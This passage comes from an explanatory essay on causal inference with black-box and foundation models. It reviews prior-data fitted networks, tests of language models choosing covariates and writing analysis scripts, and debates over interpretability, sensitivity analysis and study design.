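The gap overstates the network's advantage, because the network had in effect learned the range of true effects from its training data, while the older methods had no such information. The true effects were spread evenly between −1 and 1, so always guessing zero would have given a typical error of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, which is lower than three of the four two-stage results. When Bynum and colleagues ignored every estimate beyond ±2, the error of double machine learning with 1,000 cases fell from more than 2 to 0.26, against 0.16 for the network. Double machine learning with random forests was more accurate than the network when there were 1,000 cases and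 a recorded confounder instead of an instrument.

Knowing roughly how large an effect can be is a kind of substantive knowledge, though, and a simulator is a convenient way to encode it. The approach also looks useful where no standard estimator exists. In one test, the data contained both a confounder and an instrument. With 100 cases, the network's error was 0.15, compared with 0.59 for a method that used only the instrument and 0.81 for one that used only the confounder.

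Bynum and colleagues combined trainees from LaLonde's job-training data with people from outside the trial, as LaLonde had, but replaced everyone's earnings with the output of random neural networks. They trained an estimator on these invented earnings and tested it on the real ones. In samples of 445, 200 and 100 people, its estimates were closer to those from the randomised trial than were the estimates from a regression or a neural network fitted to each sample. They also varied less, especially in the smaller samples.

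That is encouraging because the network had never been trained on real earnings. But the comparison left out the doubly robust methods, which would have been stronger competitors, and it assumed that the recorded covariates were the right ones. Bynum and colleagues did test networks on outcomes that followed a different kind of curve from the simulated ones used in training, and the networks often did well, but the causal structure stayed the same in all these tests.

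### Models trained once for everyone

Black Box Causal Inference trains a new network for each kind of problem. Three other projects from 2025 offer ready-made networks that anyone can apply to a new dataset. They build on prior-data fitted networks, which learn from a huge number of simulated datasets and then make predictions for a new one without further training. The best known of these, TabPFN, predicts missing values in a table but does not model causes.

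*CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) builds its training data from real and artificial tables. A program picks some columns as covariates and relabels two others as the average outcomes with and without treatment. It then assigns treatment with a probability that depends only on the covariates, so ignorability holds in every training dataset. The paper proves that the ideal version of the estimate converges to the true effect as a dataset from the simulated family grows, if and only if the effects in that family are identifiable.

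*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. Its simulated worlds have many causal structures, including some with hidden confounders, and the user doesn't supply a causal diagram. In tests on more than 1,000 simulated datasets, Do-PFN did about as well as methods that had received the correct diagram. Where a hidden confounder made the effect unidentifiable, its predictions were suitably uncertain. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that performance outside these simulations "critically depends" on whether the simulated worlds capture the complexity of the real one.

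*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalFM, which leaves identification to the user and estimation to the network, as in Pearl's division of labour. Somebody who knows the subject decides whether to adjust for confounders, use an instrument, or use a mediator that carries the whole effect of the treatment.

Ma and colleagues criticise Do-PFN because its estimates may never settle on the true effect. But when the data can't determine the effect, the interval should reflect that uncertainty rather than shrink to a single point. The bigger problem is that the width of Do-PFN's intervals depends on how often hidden confounding occurred in its simulated training data, and nobody knows how often it occurs in hospital records.

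CausalPFN has the more serious problem with intervals. It does provide them, contrary to the claim in *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) that all such networks give a single number with no indication of whether to trust it. But since every dataset it learned from satisfied ignorability, its intervals don't account for a missing confounder. Balazadeh and colleagues also found that the intervals were far too narrow when the test data came from outside the training family. A correction based on how well the model predicted observed outcomes fixed this in their tests. It can't fix the problem of a missing confounder, because the model may predict observed outcomes just as well when a confounder is missing.

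### The same world with different columns

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared the three ready-made models on 40 simulated worlds. It gave the models several versions of the data from each world, with either the confounder, a mediator, an instrument, or two noisy measurements of the confounder. The true effect never changed, and every version contained enough information to identify it.

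No ready-made causal model was consistently best. CausalFM was the most accurate when the instrument was visible. In the other three versions, the most accurate approach was to put TabPFN's predictions into a formula that statisticians had derived for that situation. The comparison put CausalPFN and Do-PFN at a disadvantage because they received the instrument as an ordinary covariate, but an analyst who hands over every column without comment would supply it the same way.

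Jung and colleagues then changed how the simulated data were generated. Reversing the confounder's influence on the outcome left the true effect unchanged, but CausalPFN's estimates changed considerably. Doubling the true effect should have doubled the estimates, but Do-PFN's rose by less than that.

They also used data from the 2016 competition, where adjusting for the recorded covariates is enough to remove confounding. The table's last column gives the average squared error for the average effect.

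| Model | What it learned from | What the user must know | Error, 2016 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | Worlds where ignorability holds | That no confounder is missing | 0.11 |
| Do-PFN | Many structures, some with hidden confounders | Which columns are treatment and outcome | 12.19 |
| CausalFM | Identifiable worlds of a chosen type | Which type applies | 5.49 |
| TabPFN with a doubly robust formula | Prediction tasks | That no confounder is missing | 0.02 |

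The model that requires the least from the user performed worst, though one benchmark isn't enough to establish that this was the reason. The ranking also changed with the data. CausalPFN had the lowest error when estimating effects on particular kinds of people in one of two simulations based on LaLonde's study.

In another test, Jung and colleagues estimated the effect of treatment on outcomes recorded before three randomised trials began, where the true effect is zero. CausalFM ranked first or second among the ten methods every time. This is weaker evidence than the ranking suggests, because a method biased towards zero will do well when the true effect is zero.

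TabPFN's success suggests that much of these models' skill comes from ordinary prediction. Balazadeh and colleagues had already found that plain TabPFN was more accurate than their CausalPFN on the 2016 data, although CausalPFN had the best average rank across 310 datasets for estimating how effects vary between people. Training TabPFN further on their causal simulations improved it on most of the benchmarks, so the causal training did help.

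### The assumptions are in the simulator

A drawing in the CausalPFN paper shows the domain expert moving from choosing and tuning an estimator for the data at hand, as in the traditional workflow, to simulating the training data. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) likewise observes that existing models differ mainly in the causal structures built into their simulated data.

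A simulator has the advantage of being a program that other people can read, criticise and change. A cardiologist who couldn't write down a regression formula might still say how large an effect is plausible, or how strongly an unrecorded illness could influence treatment. Training an estimator on simulated data with hidden confounders of that strength would produce intervals that allow for them. Jung and colleagues point to early work by Alexis Bellot and Anish Dhir on training networks to handle effects that the data can only narrow to a range.

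The disadvantage is that most users will download the model and never look at the simulator. A doctor who runs CausalPFN on her hospital's records is assuming ignorability, even if she is unaware of the assumption.

*Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) proposes a definition of identifiability that a computer can test by searching for an estimator. The analyst picks a family of causal models, a sample size and an acceptable error, such as two percentage points. The effect counts as identifiable if the search finds an estimator that stays within that error for, say, 95% of the datasets simulated from those models.

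The definition covers questions that the usual theory leaves out, such as whether 100 patients are enough. It can also help with planning a study. In one simulation with hidden confounding, adding some experimental data to observational data helped a lot, but using only experimental data was worse than using none, because the experiment had assigned the treatment over a different range from the one that mattered in practice.

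Still, the answer depends on the search as well as the family. On one problem, one network design explained 47% of the variation in individual effects and another explained 89%. Estimates of individual effects sometimes got worse with more data. A failed search may therefore mean only that the analyst used the wrong network, and a successful one guarantees nothing about a hospital outside the family. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho acknowledge these limits.

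### Language models as a source of subject knowledge

Someone still has to decide which causal structures are plausible, and a language model might help. Given only the words "altitude" and "temperature", it can identify altitude as the cause and temperature as the effect. A method given only columns of numbers may be unable to tell which is which. An analyst can likewise ask a language model for likely confounders, or for a complete set of covariates to adjust for.

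Questions with well-known answers are a poor test of this ability because the answers may be in the model's training text. The model may also repeat published causal claims whether or not they are true. In Hernán's example of birth weight and IQ, a model trained on papers that attribute lower IQ to low birth weight could omit the confounder, a harmful event in the womb, from its diagram.

But experts learn from the literature too, and a cardiologist has not personally tested most of what she knows about the heart. Choosing covariates mostly requires knowing established facts, and it is easy to forget one. A language model prompted to check every missing arrow in the antidepressant diagram could well have suggested the one from depression to smoking, and it would not have skipped items out of boredom, as a person might.

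This reply is convincing when the relevant knowledge is general, but less so when it is local. No journal article would mention that the invented hospital's doctors withheld the drug from patients with weak kidneys, but a doctor who works there would know. A language model could also find out if it could read the hospital's prescribing rules or question the staff, so the doctor's advantage here comes from having access to the hospital.

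A fair test has to rule out hindsight, because a language model trained on a trial's results could favour covariates that lead to the known answer. Emulations of finished trials have the same problem. The contest that Karavani and colleagues proposed in 2019, in which teams predict the results of trials that have not yet reported, would avoid it if the model's training data ended before the results came out. The contest could test the same estimator with three sets of covariates: one chosen by experts, one chosen by a language model, and one containing everything recorded before treatment. If the estimator did no better with the language model's set than with everything recorded before treatment, the model's knowledge would have added nothing.

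### Twenty scripts for the 2016 competition

Perrett and colleagues tested how well a language model could write the analysis, which is a different skill from choosing the covariates. Ten years after the 2016 competition, they gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, then OpenAI's most advanced model for programming, the same instructions as the original black-box contestants, so it too had to write its script without seeing the data. They collected 20 independently written scripts.

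| Result | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Failed to run | 3 |
| Wildly wrong | 5 |
| Worse than most human entries, but not absurd | 4 |
| Similar to mid-ranking human entries | 8 |
| Similar to the best human entries | 0 |

The eight respectable scripts all used causal forests from an existing software package. Their estimates were better than their intervals, which were wider than those of most of the human experts but contained the true effect less often. The other nine scripts that ran used weighting or doubly robust formulas, which the model programmed from scratch and often got wrong. Some scripts weighted the sample incorrectly, and others gave extra weight to the people whose outcomes they had predicted worst.

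Two of the scripts had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. Perrett and colleagues emphasise how much more the scripts varied than the human entries, but errors this large are a poor guide to the danger in practice, because anybody who looked at the output would discard it. The script with a typical error of about 3 standard deviations is more worrying. The median true effect was 0.68, so some of that script's estimates could have been badly wrong and still looked believable.

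Running all 17 working scripts on a dataset and taking the median estimate would have removed the absurd answers, because the five bad scripts could not have pulled the median outside the range of the other twelve. This would not have produced a winning entry, but it would have been far safer than relying on one script.

None of the model's 20 scripts used BART, even though published reports of this competition and later ones had described it as a top performer. An expert who had read those reports would probably have tried BART first.

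The study supports only the conclusion that a single script from this model was an unreliable way to get an estimate. OpenAI has since replaced the model, and careful analysts do not write a script in one go. An agent that could simulate data with a known effect, run its script on them and check the results would have caught the crashes and the errors in the billions. It might also have noticed that its intervals were too narrow. Perrett and colleagues argue that if better instructions improved the results, the credit would belong to the person who wrote them. That is reasonable for detailed statistical advice, but letting an agent run its own code requires no expertise in causal inference.

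Like the original contest, the experiment could not test subject knowledge, because the instructions stated that ignorability held and the columns had no meaningful names. A newer model could therefore match the best entries of 2016 without having to decide what to adjust for.

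## When to trust a causal estimate from a black box

Nobody can check a black box's estimate of a drug's effect on a patient the way forecasters can check its prediction of a hurricane's path. Rehill and Biddle (2023) point out in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning* that success on held-out cases is therefore not enough reason to trust its causal estimates.

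A method that predicts well can still estimate effects badly. In *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, Bradic and Zhu (2021) tested random forests, which Breiman had championed for their accuracy, in a cross-fitted doubly robust estimate. Their simulated data included every confounder. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true effect.

| | 1,000 cases | 2,000 cases | 6,000 cases |
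|---|---|---|---|
| 2 covariates | 83.5% | 89.5% | 94% |
| 20 covariates | 56.6% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 200 covariates | 18.5% | 7% | 0.1% |

With 200 covariates, more data made coverage worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong number. LASSO would probably have handled those data well because they followed linear formulas, but an analyst with real data would have seen only a precise estimate.

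### Reliability without understanding

Some philosophers argue that people can be justified in relying on a process nobody understands. They build on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, the next cup will probably be good too, which isn't the case if a bad machine made it by luck.

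Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for anyone to check. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it.
2. People can establish that a process is reliable without following its steps.
3. So a person can be justified in believing the result of a process that nobody can follow.

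They list four kinds of evidence for the second premise: checks on the program and its results, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge a rather weak source because it can be idiosyncratic. Unlike Goldman, they also require reasons to think that the checks themselves are reliable.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the argument to machine learning and insists that reliability requires more than a good score. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from other people. Given one photo from each group, it would rank the criminal's higher about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on random labels, it did no better than chance, so the score wasn't due to memorising the photos. Durán still denies that the network's output is a reason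 to believe someone is a criminal. The two sets of photos could have differed in ways unrelated to crime, such as whether people were smiling.

Even if a process is reliable, further evidence can overturn the reasons it gives us to use its outputs. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls these "defeasible reasons."

For causal estimates, the weak point is the second premise. The process that has to be reliable includes the data and the choice of covariates as well as the algorithm. BART's record in competitions where the data included every confounder therefore doesn't establish that it is reliable on a hospital's files, where some confounders may be missing. Agreement between models adds little support, because models with the same covariates share the same hidden bias. The closest thing to a suitable record comes from comparing observational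 estimates with randomised trials, but it covers only certain kinds of question, such as comparisons between two drugs in insurance claims.

Defenders of opaque tools in medicine often point out that doctors already use treatments they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium affects mood. Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed they were wrong.

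These are good reasons to value testing above explanation. But even if we don't know how lithium works, anyone can follow the evidence for it, which compares patients who took it with patients who didn't. When a black box produces the causal estimate, the evidence itself is opaque.

### A trial of an opaque tool

A Swedish trial shows how researchers can measure the effect of using a black box without knowing how it works. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to breast screening with or without AI. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI arm, a neural network rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the network sent low- and intermediate-risk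 mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question was whether using AI would lead to more missed cancers. The ratio of the two rates in the first row was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just within the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the AI arm passed. The trial didn't establish that AI reduces these cancers. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload was also 44% lower with AI.

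Most of the improvement in the second row comes from finding more cancers at screening, and some of those might never have harmed the women who had them. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With AI, another 1.55 per 1,000 appeared between screenings, so the figure is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the rate between screenings had been 1.76 in both arms, the figure with AI would still have been 78%. The position paper argues that the extra cancers mostly mattered, because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Comparing deaths between the two arms would be more conclusive.

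Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so nobody had to understand the network. But the result applies to the whole arrangement, including Swedish radiologists and one company's software. An update or a different make of scanner could change the result, and the trial doesn't show which changes would matter. The trial is good evidence for using a tested black box as a tool, but not for trusting a black box's estimate of an effect that nobody has tested.

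### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that when the stakes are high, people need to understand a model as well as rely on it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects the common remedy of building a second, simpler model to explain the black box. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases that users can't identify.

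The other main premise is that readable models are usually as accurate as black boxes, or nearly as accurate, when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure. American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well. Using more answers also creates more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 answers is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or 73%.

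Rudin adds that readable models help analysts find faults in their data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and correcting the data made a bigger difference.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs as well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate a readable alternative is.

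The opposing view is that if a black box is more accurate, choosing a readable model leads to avoidable deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may still prefer the readable system, which is itself a reason to build one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with a black box more accurate. In a review of the debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

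All of this concerns prediction. The best-known example in the debate shows that a readable model can be just as wrong about causes as an opaque one.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

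Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because a model predicted they were at low risk would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 10% of other patients die with ordinary care. A model that rates asthma patients as lower risk is correct as long as the hospital doesn't use it to choose their care. But if the hospital relied on the model and sent asthma patients home, 25% of them would die. Testing the model on held-out patients wouldn't reveal this danger, because they got the same care as the patients in the training data.

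The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they didn't know what else it had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead. The regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could change its coefficient for asthma.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a flexible model that people can read:

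$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k),$$

where $p$ is the probability of death. The data determine the shape of each $f_j$, which a doctor can inspect as a graph, and a limited number of pairs of variables get a joint term. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model rated the one who died as at higher risk 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a random forest and 84.3% for logistic regression. This supports Rudin's claim that readability need not cost accuracy.

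In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients, too, got faster or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the same pattern for heart disease, and suggests that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease without anyone noticing.

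Readability helped here because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. They would have missed a false pattern that looked sensible. An expert can redraw the asthma graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but neither the model nor the records show by how much. Caruana and colleagues themselves warn against reading the graphs causally, since adding or removing one variable can change the graphs for the others.

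The underlying mistake was to use a prediction of who dies under current care to decide who would be safe at home. Anyone estimating the effect of sending patients home would have checked for overlap, which is possible even with an unreadable model, and found few asthma patients without intensive care.

### The Rashomon effect

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this problem the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. An analyst who wants the best regression with five out of 30 variables has 142,506 to choose from, and usually several fit almost as well as the best one but imply different explanations of the outcome.

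Rudin sees this as grounds for optimism, because a large set of accurate models probably includes a readable one. For causal questions, it is also a reason to distrust what the readable model seems to reveal. In the earlier example, in which sicker patients get higher doses, the true formula was

$$\text{symptoms} = 0.1 \times \text{dose} + 0.2 \times \text{severity} + \text{noise},$$

with a mean squared error of 1. The formula $0.2 \times \text{dose}$ has an error of 1.01, and so does $0.4 \times \text{severity}$. Both are as readable as a formula can be, and both predict almost perfectly as well as the truth. One doubles the effect of the dose, and the other implies that the dose does nothing.

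Double machine learning avoids this error if severity is recorded, because it is designed to estimate the treatment effect rather than only predict the outcome. The models inside it can be as opaque as the analyst likes.

### Who needs to see inside a causal model?

Rehill and Biddle give two reasons for wanting transparency when governments use causal machine learning. The first is accountability to the people affected by a policy, who may want to challenge the evidence for it. The second is usability, since transparency helps analysts and officials understand the causes at work and notice mistakes, such as creating bias by adjusting for the wrong variable.

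A causal model usually informs a decision that officials make, whereas a predictive model may determine the decision automatically. Somebody who loses a benefit therefore needs to know how officials used the causal estimate, which they couldn't learn from even a perfectly readable model. An analyst looking for a harmful covariate, by contrast, does need information about the model.

They tested the available tools on a causal forest that used an Australian household survey to estimate how the effect of more schooling would vary between people. Tools for explaining predictive models were poorly suited to it, partly because a causal forest first predicts treatment and outcome with two other models. Explaining only the final forest reveals little about how the analysis dealt with confounding.

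Replacing the forest with a readable model raised the error more than Rehill and Biddle could accept. This is evidence against assuming that Rudin's experience with prediction carries over to effects that vary between people, but they used only one dataset and had no true effects to measure the error against. Transparency matters less for a single average effect, where the reader mostly needs to know which covariates the analyst included, whom the analyst excluded, and whether the estimate holds up under external tests.

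### Design before adjustment

Those outside tests belong to study design, and a third group in this dispute thinks design matters more than the choice between experts and algorithms. Rubin argued for this view in "For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis" (2008), and Rosenbaum has written much of the theory. Keele and Small, who also put design first, recommend placebo tests and good natural experiments as well as negative controls.

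In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control assign a treatment almost at random. During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, two water companies had pipes running down the same streets. One drew its water from the Thames where the city's sewage flowed, while the other had recently moved its intake upstream. The physician John Snow found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among the first company's customers and 37 among the second's. Both companies served households of every kind, so a simple comparison was convincing decades before scientists accepted that a bacterium causes cholera. To make that comparison, Snow needed local knowledge of which company supplied each house and where its water came from.

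Such situations are rare, and adjustment can still matter in them. For example, people in Chile had no control over whether an earthquake occurred, but its estimated effect on trauma still depended heavily on the experts' matching priorities.

Negative controls, which test for an effect where there should be none, work best when the suspected confounders would affect the control in much the same way as the real outcome. In a 2006 study of about 72,500 older Americans, Lisa Jackson and colleagues found that vaccinated people were 44% less likely to die during the flu season than unvaccinated people. But before the season began, when a flu vaccine could have prevented few if any deaths, they were 61% less likely to die. Healthier people had evidently been more likely to get vaccinated. Adjusting for the diagnoses in their records did not remove the difference, so a more flexible fit to the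 same diagnoses would probably have failed too.

The placebo test that the job-training data failed works in the same way, with earnings from before the training as the control.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If vaccinated and unvaccinated people had been equally likely to break a leg, they could still have differed in frailty near death, since very ill people may rarely go out. Choosing a control that shares the important confounders requires knowledge of the subject. Still, these tests suit black boxes well because they check the algorithm, the data and the covariates together, as Durán and Formanek's second premise requires, and nobody has to inspect the model's inner workings to run them.

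### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Researchers can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, expresses that strength as a single number.

Suppose treated patients are $R$ times as likely as untreated ones to have the outcome, after adjustment. Could a hidden confounder account for all of it? In the worst case, every treated patient has the confounder. Let it be $x$ times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and let it multiply the risk by $x$. In Bross's formula, which the algorithm for insurance claims used to rank covariates, this means $p_1 = 1$, $p_0 = 1/x$ and $r = x$. The confounder then creates a false risk ratio of

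$$\frac{x}{\frac{1}{x}(x-1)+1} = \frac{x^2}{2x-1}.$$

Setting this equal to $R$ and solving for $x$ gives

$$\text{E-value} = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is $2 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 3.4. A confounder that was 3.4 times as common among the treated and multiplied the risk by 3.4 could be just strong enough to explain the whole association. If one of these links were stronger, the other could be weaker. For instance, a confounder ten times as common among the treated would need to multiply the risk by only 2.25.

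Analysts should also apply the formula to the end of the confidence interval nearest 1. If the interval around that risk ratio of 2 ran from 1.2 to 3.3, a confounder with both links equal to 1.7 could make the result statistically insignificant.

In the study of heavy smokers and matched nonsmokers, there were 122 pairs in which exactly one person died of lung cancer, and in 110 of them it was the smoker. That gives a risk ratio of about 9.2 and an E-value of nearly 18. It is hard to think of a gene that makes people 18 times as likely to smoke and also multiplies their risk of lung cancer by 18. By contrast, an advertisement estimated to raise sales by 5% has an E-value of 1.3, so even a slight tendency for likely buyers to see more ads could account for the whole effect.

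The E-value depends only on the estimate. Two studies with a risk ratio of 2 get the same E-value, about 3.4, even if one adjusted for 500 covariates and the other for none, although a strong confounder is much more likely to be missing from the second. To judge whether 3.4 is large, a researcher has to know what else affects the treatment and the outcome.

Rosenbaum's version, for matched pairs, starts from how people came to be treated. Suppose a hidden trait could make one member of a pair up to $\Gamma$ times as likely as the other to be the smoker. If smoking had no effect, the smoker would be the one who died in at most $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$ of those 122 pairs, on average. With $\Gamma = 5$, that is about 102 pairs, and the chance of 110 or more is 3%. With $\Gamma = 6$, it is about 105 pairs, and the chance rises to 10%. A hidden trait would therefore have to raise the odds of smoking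 about sixfold, and predict lung cancer almost perfectly, to plausibly explain the result.

### Analysts who can choose their answer

All these designs rely on people's judgement, so analysts can influence the result to suit themselves. In a study published in 2018, 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, with estimated odds ratios ranging from 0.89 to 2.93. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs did not readily explain the differences, which suggests that careful analysts can unintentionally reach very different answers.

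Beliefs may matter more on a political question. In another project, 71 teams used the same survey data to estimate how immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. George Borjas and Nate Breznau found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects, and teams who opposed it more negative ones. The two groups had also built their models differently. Researchers may check a model harder when they dislike its answer, so this doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

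Automation removes only some of an analyst's choices, although defenders of black boxes can fairly say that an algorithm has no opinion about immigration. The 29 teams in the football study used 21 different sets of covariates, and they would still have had to choose covariates with a flexible method. Automation also adds choices, such as which learners and random seed to use and the lowest propensity score to allow. Durán notes that people largely decide a neural network's settings, and that developers can fairly easily manufacture high accuracy by adjusting them. An analyst who runs a black box 40 times and reports one run has as much freedom to choose a result as any expert, and readers are less likely to suspect it.

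Preregistration, or publishing the plan before the analysis, limits both kinds of freedom. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when trials had to register that outcome in advance. Other things changed over the same years, including the care that control patients got, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

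A plan offers less protection in an observational study, because the data usually exist already and the analyst may have looked at them. Rubin's rule of hiding the outcomes is stronger if somebody else holds them. A hospital could give researchers the covariates and treatments, and release the data on deaths only after the researchers had registered the covariates, the program and its settings, the rule for dropping patients, and the negative controls. Experts could still revise the design as often as they liked until then, as Rosenbaum did in the bone density study. A black box that needs outcomes to fit its model could run once after the release, exactly as registered.
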